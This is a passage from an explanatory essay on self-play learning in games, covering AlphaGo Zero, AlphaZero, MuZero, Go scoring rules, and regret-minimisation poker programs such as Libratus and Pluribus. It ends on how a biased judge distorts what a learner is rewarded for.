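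Training may need less search than AlphaGo Zero used, at least in small games. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a network without tree search. For each position, their program used the rules to generate every position one move away, took the best of the network's values for these, and trained the network towards that number. They tested it on Connect Four and a small version of Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of the board. Both games have perfect solvers, so the researchers could measure the true error of each value.

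The simpler program learned more accurate values than the researchers' own version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. On a scale where +1 means winning every game and −1 means losing every game, it scored −0.09 against that version at Connect Four and +0.38 at Hex. The AlphaZero version ran 512 simulations per move, while the simpler program evaluated at most 7 positions in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

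In Othello and 9 × 9 Go, however, the simpler program lost to a program that searched. Its values were still good, since the searching program became stronger when Boige and colleagues used them in its search. They did not test full-size Go or chess, and they don't claim that search is unnecessary. Their method removes the deep search but still needs a simulator that uses the rules to list the legal moves, produce the next positions and score the finished games.

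### Three days, then forty

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same time limits that AlphaGo Lee had played under in its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

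Silver and colleagues then started again from random weights with a network twice as deep. The new program played 29 million games in 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method and kind of network, but it started from human games and had some hand-made features. The result shows that the program could do without human games, but it isn't a clean test of whether they hurt, because Master differed in other ways too.

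In its training games, the program captured stones greedily after three hours, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence and had learned the basics of keeping groups alive. It learned ladders surprisingly late. These are long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, and humans learn them in their first lessons.

### Copying experts and beating them

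The network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games, mentioned in the first section, had almost the same loss function as AlphaGo Zero's, but they gave the error in the value much less weight to stop the network from memorising results. The main difference was the target π, which was the output of the search for AlphaGo Zero, while for the other network it was 1 for the move the human had played and 0 for all the rest.

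So AlphaGo Zero's network is an imitator too, but the player it imitates keeps getting better, because each improvement in the network also improves the search that produces its next targets. A database of human games doesn't improve as a network trains on it.

On a set of professional games, the network trained on human games picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, while the stronger, self-taught network picked it only 49.0% of the time. The larger network from the 40-day run picked it 51.3% of the time. We would expect a program that starts from random play to agree with professionals more as it improves, because professional moves are usually good. But past a certain point, agreement doesn't reliably show which of two programs is stronger.

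If we graded the self-taught network by how often it agreed with professionals, we would mark 51% of its choices as wrong. Some surely were mistakes, but others were at least as good as the professional's move. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between them, so someone has to play the games out to find out which moves are improvements.

In corner openings, for example, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak move after 10 hours of training. By 47 hours, it favoured the 3-3 invasion, which is also common in professional play. Later it moved on to a variation that professionals hadn't known. A teacher who rewarded professional-looking moves would have encouraged this progress until about the 47th hour and then held the program back.

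The paper is inconsistent about whether the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win professional games. The main text claims it was, but a table at the end gives it an average squared error of 0.207, against 0.177 for the self-taught network (lower is better). If the table is right, the self-taught network was better at judging who was ahead, even though it was worse at predicting professionals' moves.

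The human-trained network learned mostly from amateur games, so this result doesn't show how well a program could do by copying only the best players. It also doesn't show what a program could learn from experts' approval instead of their moves. An expert may recognise a good move he would never have found himself, so a program that learned from his approval could become better than he is. But this only works for moves whose merit he can see. Three world-class commentators approved of Joe Sylvester's 4-4 in backgammon, and they would have rewarded a program for playing it.

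### The same method in chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero was still partly built for Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed most of the Go-specific parts to make AlphaZero, which they describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or a reflection, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero didn't do this, because chess pawns only move forwards, so rotating a chess position changes it. It also dropped the 400-game test for new networks and always generated games with the latest one. AlphaGo Zero's search settings were tuned for Go, whereas AlphaZero used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of noise and the learning-rate schedule. Since chess and shogi games can end in draws, AlphaZero's value function estimated the expected outcome instead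 of the chance of winning.

The researchers trained a separate network for each game, starting each from random weights. The opponents were Stockfish in chess, which had won the 2016 computer championship, and Elmo in shogi, which had won the 2017 one.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
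| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | Won 61% of games |

The 2017 paper had reported a shorter chess match, played at one minute per move, in which AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. In the longer match, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version of Stockfish with a strong library of openings.

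AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network presumably compensated by directing the search to fewer, better lines.

AlphaZero's success in chess means that self-play can work without the dice and the smooth value function that Tesauro thought had helped TD-Gammon, as long as something else makes the program explore and look ahead. But AlphaZero, like TD-Gammon, met all five conditions from the first section.

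AlphaZero's method did not produce perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained a program of the same type on Connect Four, and only 78.5% of its self-play moves were optimal according to a perfect solver. Even superhuman Go programs have since lost to opponents that found their weaknesses.

The training times in the table understate the computation involved. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours because 5,000 first-generation TPUs were generating games at the same time, producing 44 million in all, or about 1,360 a second. A single chip would have needed more than five years for the chess run and nearly 180 years for the Go run. Each game took little computation, but the method needed so many games that the total was enormous. Only 16 chips, of a newer generation, trained the network.

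## Did the rules have to be given, and who decides who won?

AlphaGo Zero started without human games, but it didn't start with nothing. Silver and colleagues listed everything about Go that they had built into its training and its search:

1. The rules, including a limit of 722 moves per game, twice the number of points on the board.
2. A scoring method called Tromp-Taylor, for self-play games and for finished games inside the search.
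3. The shape of the board. The network's input was a 19 × 19 grid, like a small image.
4. The symmetries. Besides rotations and reflections, these include swapping the colours, which changes nothing apart from White's extra points.

The second item, scoring, ought to be part of the rules. It is listed separately because when people play Go, they decide part of the score themselves.

### Agreeing which stones are dead

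Go players usually stop before capturing everything they could. A stone that has no way to escape is called dead. Both players can see this, so they take it off the board when the game is over.

Under the *Japanese Rules of Go* (1989), written by Japan's two professional associations, the Nihon Kiin and the Kansai Kiin, play stops when both players pass in succession. The game ends only once they agree which stones are alive and which are dead, and this depends on moves that neither has played. A stone is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, or if capturing it would let its owner play a new stone that the opponent could not capture.

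If one player wants to resume the game, the other must accept but may move first. This can produce a deadlock if, after stopping, both players notice a point that would win the game for whoever plays there. Neither will ask to resume, since the other would then get the point. If they also can't agree to end the game, both lose. According to the preamble, players should apply the rules "in a spirit of good sense and mutual trust".

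Two copies of an untrained program may both pass at any moment, which ends the game. Silver and colleagues point out that human scoring is not well defined if this happens before the boundaries between territories are settled. A referee could have scored these games, but at one minute per game, the 4.9 million games of the three-day training run would have taken more than nine years.

Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* has a scoring rule that needs no agreement between the players. Players get one point for each of their stones on the board, and one for each empty point that connects, through other empty points, only to their own stones. After two consecutive passes, every stone still on the board counts, even if it is dead.

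*Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* gives a position where this makes a difference, on a six-point board with White to move.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | White | Black | empty |
| **1** | empty | Black | empty |

The white stone is dead. Its only empty neighbour is a1, and if White played there, both white stones would have no empty neighbours, which most rule sets forbid. Black can capture the stone by playing at a1.

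If both players pass now and agree that the white stone is dead, they remove it. Black then owns all six points and wins by 6.

If the players pass and apply the Tromp-Taylor count, Black scores 4 points, two for its stones and two for the empty points on the right. White scores 1 for its single stone. The empty point a1 touches both colours, so it counts for neither, and Black wins by only 3. If White had received 4.5 points for moving second, the two procedures would produce different winners.

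But if White passes, Black can capture at a1 instead of passing. Black then has three stones, and the other three points connect only to them, so Black wins by 6 under the Tromp-Taylor count too. White can't prevent this by playing on the right instead, because Black can still capture everything.

The rule therefore doesn't need a way to identify a dead stone. Black has to prove the stone is dead by capturing it, or lose three points. A program that learns from results has a reason to finish such captures before it passes.

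Tromp and Taylor treat agreement as a "practical shortcut". After two passes in a row, the players may agree on which stones to remove, but if they can't agree and each passes again, the game ends as it stands. The American Go Association's rule is similar. Players who disagree about a group resume play, and any stones still on the board after each player has passed twice count as alive. According to the Association's introduction to its rules, this stops a player from maliciously refusing ever to agree.

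AlphaGo Zero played its test and tournament games under Chinese rules, which are close to the Tromp-Taylor rules. Its matches therefore also checked that what it had learned under Tromp-Taylor's mechanical count worked in a version of the game that people play.

### Playing out a Japanese dispute

Black lost no points by capturing the white stone because Tromp-Taylor scoring counts stones as well as empty points. Japanese scoring, which counts empty territory and captured stones, is less convenient because each move inside one's own territory loses a point.

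In the small position, if both players agree that the white stone is dead, Black gets four empty points and one prisoner, for a total of 5. If Black has to capture the stone while White passes, Black's own stone fills a1, leaving three empty points and one prisoner, for a total of 4. White could therefore gain a point by denying that the stone is dead, even though it obviously is.

KataGo's developer wanted rules for this Go program, which also learns by self-play, that were close to the Japanese ones but that two programs could use without an outside judge. Under these rules, play continues through two "cleanup" phases after the game would normally stop. In the second phase, every move earns one point, which makes up for the territory it fills. In the example, Black captures the stone and scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, the same as by agreement, so White no longer gains anything by refusing to agree.

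The first cleanup phase deals with ko, a shape in which the players could capture and recapture one stone forever. In normal play, a player who has just lost a stone in a ko must play somewhere else before recapturing. A good choice is a ko threat, a move the opponent has to answer, because the player can then recapture on the next turn. Threats on one side of the board can therefore save a group on the other side.

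The Japanese rules exclude such rescues when the players determine which stones are dead. At that stage, a player may recapture in a ko only after passing for that ko, so threats elsewhere don't help. KataGo's rules similarly block the recapture until the player uses a turn to remove the block. The author introduces this change before the one-point bonus because adding both at once could start a strange fight over who passes first, with each player hoping to make a necessary defensive move when it earns a point.

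Here the result of playing on depends on the rules. Under the Japanese rules, a shape called bent four in the corner is dead regardless of ko threats elsewhere on the board. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* covers five rule sets, and for four of them its entry for this shape is "Play it out". A group that is dead under the Japanese rules might survive under other rules if its owner has a ko threat that the opponent cannot remove. KataGo's author chose ko rules that reproduce the Japanese result.

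KataGo's rules don't always give the same result as Japan's 1989 rules. In a rare position called "three points without capturing", correct play under KataGo's rules usually gives Black three points, as Japanese tradition did. The 1989 rules treat the position as a seki, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other and neither scores territory, so Black has to settle for two points to get anything.

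An earlier version of KataGo's rules also contained a mistake. It listed "double ko death", a way of killing a group that involves two kos, among the cases it handled correctly, but its treatment of a basic form did not match the Japanese rules. The author fixed this around the start of 2021. Networks trained under the old rules could still misjudge these positions after the fix, because they had learned the error.

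So human judgment was still needed to compare the results with accepted rulings and decide which differences to tolerate. But the author could do this while writing the rules, and any number of games could then be scored without him. A referee would have had to judge each disputed game separately.

A rule could replace the players' agreement because they were agreeing on a prediction. Calling a group dead means predicting that the opponent could capture it, and further play can test this. If Go players had to agree on whose stones formed the more beautiful pattern, playing more moves would not help. Two philosophers who disagree about free will can also keep arguing, but it isn't clear what outcome would settle their disagreement the way a capture settles whether a group is dead.

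### Can a program learn the rules for itself?

AlphaGo Zero used the rules both in its training games and in its search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed the rules from the search. Their program, MuZero, plans with a model of the game that it learned from playing.

The model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

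s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function, h, takes what the program has observed so far, such as the current board and a few earlier ones, and turns it into a hidden state, s⁰, which is a large array of numbers. The array need not look like a board or contain enough information to redraw one.

The dynamics function, g, replaces the simulator. It takes a hidden state and a possible move, aᵏ, and returns the next hidden state. It also predicts any immediate reward, rᵏ, which matters in video games, where players score points along the way.

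Like AlphaZero's network, the prediction function, f, outputs probabilities for the next move, pᵏ, and an estimate of the outcome, vᵏ, but it computes them from a hidden state.

Suppose MuZero is choosing a move in Go. It applies h once to the current position. To examine a move, it applies g, and then f to the result. To examine a reply, it applies g again to the new hidden state. The search tree grows much as AlphaZero's does, but it contains hidden states instead of boards, and MuZero doesn't check whether the moves it simulates are legal.

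For training, MuZero takes a position from a game it has actually played and applies g to the next five moves of that game. At each step it compares its predictions with what happened. In board games the loss is

l = Σ [(zₖ − vᵏ)² − πₖᵀ log pᵏ] + c‖θ‖², where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, …, 5

Here πₖ contains the search probabilities from the real position k moves later, and zₖ is the final result of the game for the player to move there. This is AlphaGo Zero's loss, except that MuZero has to make the same predictions for positions it has only simulated with its learned model. MuZero can't reliably predict who will win after a capture unless its hidden state represents the capture in some form, so it has to learn whatever parts of the rules affect the result.

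MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. It trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but when it searched with its learned model for up to 10 seconds per move in Go, it still played as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules. MuZero also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, though extra search helped less there, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move.

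### What is in the learned model?

MuZero's model is not a copy of the game's rules. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero with an extra network that turned hidden states back into pictures of the board. In 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures were accurate a few moves ahead, but some stones were blurry by 20 moves ahead.

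The search also reached impossible positions. In one Gomoku search, it placed a stone on an occupied point. In another line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. This did little harm, because the model's estimate still favoured Black. In tests on 500 games, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

Guei and colleagues think MuZero plays well anyway because its search, like AlphaZero's, averages many estimates. In Go, averaging over 15 or more steps gave a much smaller error than a single estimate far ahead. More search kept improving play in both board games, but in the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where the model was worse, play deteriorated once the search reached thousands of simulations.

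A learned model may also be unreliable for moves that the program rarely plays. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model became less accurate the more a policy differed from the ones that had produced its training data, which limited how much the program could improve by planning. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because its policy steers it towards familiar moves, for which the model is more accurate. The experiments used Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, so the effect may be smaller in board games.

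AlphaZero's simulator is as accurate for strange moves as for ordinary ones. MuZero's learned model has no such guarantee, but MuZero still plays real games. If an error in the model makes a bad move look good, MuZero may play that move and lose, and the lost game then becomes training data.

### What MuZero still received

In the headline of their 2020 announcement, *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described a program that had mastered these games "without rules". The phrase fairly describes the program's search, but not its training. In an appendix to the earlier paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues list three places where AlphaZero used the rules in its search, and explain what MuZero does instead.

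| Use of the rules in the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the next position | Simulator | Learned dynamics function |
| Ruling out illegal moves | At every position in the tree | Only at the current, real position |
| Recognising a finished game | Stops and uses the true result | Continues and uses its own estimate |

So MuZero received a list of legal moves before each real move. When it searched further ahead, it had no such list, but it quickly learned to give little probability to moves that never occurred in its games. In a comment on his blog post *MuZero Intuition* (2020), Schrittwieser wrote that MuZero can also work without the list, because if it is allowed to try illegal moves, it learns that they have low value. But the environment then has to penalise those moves, which it can do only if the rules are built into it.

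The designers' knowledge of the rules also shaped the input. In chess they gave MuZero the last 100 board positions, compared with eight in Go, so that it could predict draws correctly. Some draws depend on what happened many moves earlier, which the current board does not show.

MuZero played its self-play games in the true environment, where a program containing the rules updated the board after every move, determined when the game was over, and supplied the final result as a reward of −1, 0 or +1. MuZero used the rules once per move, for the move it actually played, while AlphaZero used them for every new position in its search, which could mean hundreds of times per move.

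A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reduces the number of real games further by searching positions from old games again with the latest network, which gives it better moves to learn from. On the Atari games it used 200 million frames, compared with 20 billion for the main version. Its median score was lower, but still about seven times that of human testers. Schrittwieser explains in *MuZero Intuition* that the program can recompute the search for a stored game, but cannot change the moves played or the rewards it received.

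A program can therefore plan without being given a simulator, at least in games it can play millions of times to learn its own. MuZero didn't have to know the rules, but something still had to apply fixed rules consistently, or its model would have been learning a game that kept changing.

MuZero did not test whether a program can learn without the result of the game, but its loss function suggests that it can't. If we replaced the real result z with MuZero's own estimate v, the first term of the loss would become (v − v)², which is always zero. A network that rated every position as even would then have no error in its values, and the search would have no basis for preferring one move to another.

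## Why did self-play also work in poker, where cards are hidden?

MuZero had to learn its own model of Go and chess, but it could always see the whole board. Poker players can't see each other's cards, which makes ordinary look-ahead unreliable even for a program that knows the rules, as a small card game shows.

Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ben gets a king. Ann gets an ace or a queen, with equal probability, and only she sees which. She can check, in which case they compare cards and the higher one takes the pot, or she can bet one more chip. If she bets, Ben can fold and give her the pot, or he can call by adding a chip, and then they compare cards.

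Suppose Ben holds the king and Ann has bet. If she bets only with the ace, Ben loses two chips whenever he calls, so he should fold and lose one. If she always bets with the queen too, he is as likely to win two chips as to lose two, so calling breaks even on average and is better than folding. Ben has the same card and has seen the same bet in both cases, but the value of his position depends on what he believes about Ann's card, which depends on what she would have done with the other card.

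AlphaGo Zero's search could assign a single number to each position in its tree. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* why this cannot be done when information is hidden. The value of a decision then depends both on how the players will act afterwards and on how they acted, or would have acted, up to that point.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* uses rock-paper-scissors to show how badly the search can go wrong. Suppose a program chooses first and keeps its choice secret. It looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will pick each reply a third of the time, which is the equilibrium policy. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so the program may as well always play rock. But if it does, the values are no longer correct, because the opponent can switch to paper and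 win every time.

In chess or Go, a perfect player never needs to randomise. With hidden information, an optimal policy often has to mix its moves, as Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*. Ann should bet with every ace and with one queen in three. A bet then means a queen a quarter of the time, so a call earns Ben

¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1,

exactly what he gets by folding. Ben should call two bets in three. Betting with a queen then earns Ann ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 2 = −1, which is what she gets by checking it. Neither can gain by changing only their own policy, so these two policies are an equilibrium.

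### Learning from regret

Algebra can find these fractions for a three-card game, but poker needs a method that scales to much larger games. Nearly every strong poker program uses a method built on a simple rule called regret matching.

The regret for a move is what it would have earned minus what the player actually earned. Say a player's rock loses to paper, for a score of −1. Paper would have tied and scored 0, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won and scored 1, so its regret is 2. Rock's regret is 0. The rule is to play each move with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero:

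p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b), where the sum runs over all moves b

So the next policy plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. (If no move has a positive total, the player picks at random.)

Suppose the player then plays scissors and loses to rock. This round adds a regret of 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

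An opponent who knew these numbers could exploit them, and the current policy may cycle forever. The average of all the policies used so far is much more stable. Whatever the opponent does, a player who uses regret matching can expect their average regret to shrink towards zero at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds.

In a two-player zero-sum game, minimizing both players' average regret is enough to find an equilibrium. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues state the theorem in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. If both players' average regret is below ε, then neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average policy while the other keeps theirs.

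Suppose player 1 has earned v per round on average. The game is zero-sum, so player 2 has earned −v. Player 1's regret is below ε, so no fixed policy would have earned more than v + ε against what player 2 did, which is the same as playing against player 2's average policy. By the same argument, no policy earns player 2 more than −v + ε against player 1's average policy, so that average policy earns player 1 at least v − ε against anyone. Against player 2's average policy, player 1 can therefore gain at most 2ε by switching from the average policy to another. The argument would fail if the game weren't zero-sum, because we couldn't infer player 1's worst score from player 2's best.

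### From one decision to a whole hand

A poker player makes many decisions in a hand, each without knowing the opponent's cards. Zinkevich and colleagues group the situations a player can't tell apart and keep a separate set of regrets for each group. In our small game, Ann has one group for the ace and one for the queen, and Ben has a single group for facing a bet.

Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeats four steps:

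1. Take both players' current policies, which start out random.
2. For each group and each available action, work out what the player would earn on average by taking that action there and otherwise playing as before. Subtract what the current policy earns from that point.
3. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent would bring the player to that point if the player were trying to get there. Add the result to the action's total. (This "if" is what makes the regret counterfactual.)
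4. Apply regret matching to the totals in each group to get the next policies.

When Ann holds the queen in the first round, she bets half of the time and Ben calls half of the time. A bet would earn her ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5 and a check −1, so she averages −0.75. Her regret is therefore 0.25 for betting and −0.25 for checking, and in the second round she bets with every queen.

But Ben has been learning too, and now calls every bet. Betting earns Ann −2, and checking would have earned −1, so checking gains a regret of 1 and betting gains none. The totals are 0.25 for betting and 0.75 for checking. In the third round she therefore bluffs with one queen in four, which is close to the equilibrium of one in three. (The weight in step 3 is ½ each time, the chance of getting a queen, so leaving it out doesn't change the proportions.)

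Ben is still calling everything, so in the fourth round she stops bluffing altogether. After enough rounds without bluffs, folding starts to look better to Ben, and bluffing becomes profitable again. Her policy keeps changing, but its average over all these rounds approaches bluffing with one queen in three. The program learns this without being taught to bluff or told what a bluff is.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret never exceeds the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets. A program can therefore reduce the regret at each decision separately and still approach an equilibrium of the whole game. They tested this on a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em with about 1.6 trillion states. After 200 million rounds, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but a perfect opponent could have won less than 0.013 small bets per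 hand from it.

All this depends on being able to find out what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. In a casino, a player who folds usually never learns whether a call would have won. In self-play, the program has both players' policies and all the cards, so it can go back to any decision, choose differently and play the hand to the end. The rules determine the result of the replayed hand exactly as they do for the original.

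### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with an equilibrium policy won't lose on average to any opponent, as long as the two alternate seats. Alternating matters because one seat may be better than the other. In the small game, Ann's equilibrium policy wins her an average of a third of a chip per hand whether Ben calls or folds, and Ben's equilibrium policy keeps her from winning more than that. A player who uses both policies and takes each seat equally often therefore at least breaks even on average.

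This is a much better place for learning to stop than the mediocre stable states that worried Pollack and Blair, where two copies of a program stop exposing each other's mistakes but an outside opponent could still exploit them. Here there are no mistakes for any opponent to exploit.

A policy that doesn't lose on average won't necessarily win. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy ties on average even against someone who always plays rock. In poker, an equilibrium policy does win money from opponents' mistakes, though a player who adapted to those mistakes could often win more.

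Programs for large games only get near an equilibrium, and exploitability measures how far off they are. It is how much worse a policy does against its best-responding opponent than an equilibrium policy would. If Ann never bluffs, Ben can fold to every bet and she breaks even, so her policy is exploitable by a third of a chip per hand.

A program can win matches and still be highly exploitable. Poker researchers measure results in mbb, or thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, and professionals consider winning 50 mbb per hand a good result. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of programs from the annual computer poker competition, including top programs from 2016. A fairly simple method of attack could win more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of them, more than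 four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

### Four poker programs

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others over four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of every bet, which keeps the two-player game to just under 10¹⁴ decision points. That is few enough for a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation to cover the whole game.

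Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe the program that did this, Cepheus, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015). They call the game "essentially weakly solved", which roughly means that their policy for playing from the start of a hand was too close to an equilibrium for the difference to matter. They based this claim on a calculation of the policy's exploitability, so they didn't need a match against people. The same calculation proved that the dealer has an advantage, as players had long believed.

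In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any number of chips, and the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Poker programs usually relied on the solution to a smaller game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they rounded the opponent's bets to the nearest allowed size. The competition programs worked this way, which probably explains why they were so easy to exploit.

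DeepStack solves a new piece of the game each time it acts. This requires look-ahead that works with hidden cards and a new kind of value function. The function's input includes each player's range, which is the probability of every hand they could hold given how they have played. Its output is a separate value for every possible hand. Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks that compute these values on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations, which the program solved by the regret method. They used no human games. During play, one graphics card solved each piece in under five seconds.

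The DeepStack paper proves that, with accurate values and enough computation, its method can be made as hard to exploit as one likes. To play at human speed, though, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes, and the paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover this shortcut. The attack that had beaten the competition programs lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb per hand, although a cleverer attack might still have succeeded.

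Libratus (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) first computed a rough plan for the whole game by self-play. When a hand reached its third betting round, the program worked out a more detailed plan for the rest of it. It couldn't treat the rest of the hand as a separate game, for the same reason that Ben can't value his king without knowing how Ann plays her queens. So it looked for a plan that would leave the opponent little or no better off than the rough plan did, whatever hand she held. In one simplified version of poker, solving late situations in isolation raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb per hand, while the safer method reduced it to about 10. The isolated method did better in another version, but a program can't rely on that happening.

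Libratus also improved its plan during the match. Each night, it computed exact responses to up to three bet sizes that its opponents used often and that its plan had been rounding badly to other sizes.

Pluribus (2019) extended the approach to six players. Its search looked ahead a limited distance, then assumed each player could choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, such as folding more or raising more. A predictable plan does badly against opponents who can switch like this, so the search avoided plans comparable to always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

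These are the results against people, with margins in mbb per hand:

| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Margin | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | More than 4 standard errors above zero |
| Libratus | 4 specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, one copy | 5 professionals at a time, from a group of 13 | 10,000 | 48 | Standard error 25 |
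| Pluribus, five copies | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 32 | Standard error 15 |

DeepStack's opponents weren't specialists in the two-player game, as Brown and Sandholm point out, so its margin is less impressive than it looks next to the others. Only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and DeepStack beat 10 of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. Libratus beat each of its four opponents, who were among the best specialists and shared a $200,000 prize pool. Its p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce such a result, calculated as if the hands were independent. They weren't quite independent, since both sides adapted during the match, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead of this size over 120,000 hands.

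The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its margin in the first experiment was 48 mbb per hand with a standard error of 25, which gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which gives p = 0.028, but this experiment alone is still borderline evidence that Pluribus does better than break even. The second experiment strengthens the case. Pluribus played Darren Elias, who held the record for World Poker Tour titles according to Carnegie Mellon University, and Chris Ferguson, who had won six World Series of Poker events. Elias lost 40 mbb per hand and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss was small enough to be luck.

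Pluribus won at a table with more than two players, where an equilibrium policy can lose, so it lacked the guarantee that the other programs were built around. Brown and Sandholm therefore made beating strong humans the goal and used matches to test whether they had reached it. The program could learn without a theorem about where its learning would lead, because the rules still determined who won each hand.

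Libratus used far more computing than Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus*, a short companion paper, puts the program's total at about 25 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). About 13 million went on experiments and evaluation, and 6 million on the rough plan. The rough plan for Pluribus took 12,400 core hours, or eight days on a single server, and renting that server time would have cost about $144.

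Experts could learn from Pluribus's play, as they had from TD-Gammon's. It supported their view that most players should avoid limping, which means just matching the big blind at the start of a hand. Pluribus limped early in its training but gradually stopped. However, it often made a "donk bet", opening a round of betting after ending the previous one with a call, which is conventionally considered a beginner's mistake.

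### A noisy score and a biased one

Programs could learn poker from the results of self-play even though a single hand is very weak evidence of who the better player is. A beginner with two aces will usually beat a champion with a poor hand, whereas in chess the better player usually wins.

Self-play can work in poker because the result of a hand is a noisy but unbiased measure of skill. The cards favour neither player in the long run, so if the players alternate seats, the expected result of a hand equals the difference in how well they play. As in backgammon rollouts, the luck averages out, but only over a great many hands. Zinkevich and colleagues estimated that a player with an edge of 10 thousandths of a small bet per hand would need over a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand,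 and even the 80,000 hands of that match may have been too few to show statistically which side was better.

A program can get through millions of hands in self-play, but people can't. The DeepStack and Pluribus researchers therefore used a method called AIVAT, which removes part of the luck from each result. Suppose that the last card is about to come. By the program's own estimates, its hand will be worth 10 chips if the card is a heart and −2 if it isn't, and a quarter of the remaining cards are hearts. Before the card comes, the hand is worth

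¼ × 10 − ¾ × 2 = 1.

If a heart comes, the program has been lucky by 9 chips, so AIVAT subtracts 9 from its result. If not, it has been unlucky by 3 chips, so AIVAT adds 3. The corrections average zero, because ¼ × 9 − ¾ × 3 = 0.

The corrections would still average zero if we replaced 10 and −2 with any other numbers, because the rules fix the probability of a heart. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, but they don't favour either side. In the DeepStack match, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, which made the result as precise as playing about 44 times as many hands would have. The estimated margin barely moved, from 492 to 486, but it was now more than 20 standard errors above zero instead of 4.

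Suppose an official gives a bonus of 100 mbb per hand to whichever player has the more elegant style. A player who is better by 50 mbb per hand, but less elegant, will finish 50 mbb per hand behind. Playing more hands doesn't help, because it averages out the luck but not the bonus. Luck hides the bonus after a hundred hands, but after ten million we would be very confident that the weaker player is better. A program trained on these scores would learn to play elegantly wherever that raised its score more than good poker did.

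This is the error to worry about when a judge decides who won a philosophical debate. Careless mistakes that favor no particular side average out over many debates, as bad cards do over many hands. But a judge who always prefers confident speakers is like the official, and more debates won't correct that preference. AIVAT can't remove it either, because AIVAT works only for luck whose probabilities are known.

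### After poker

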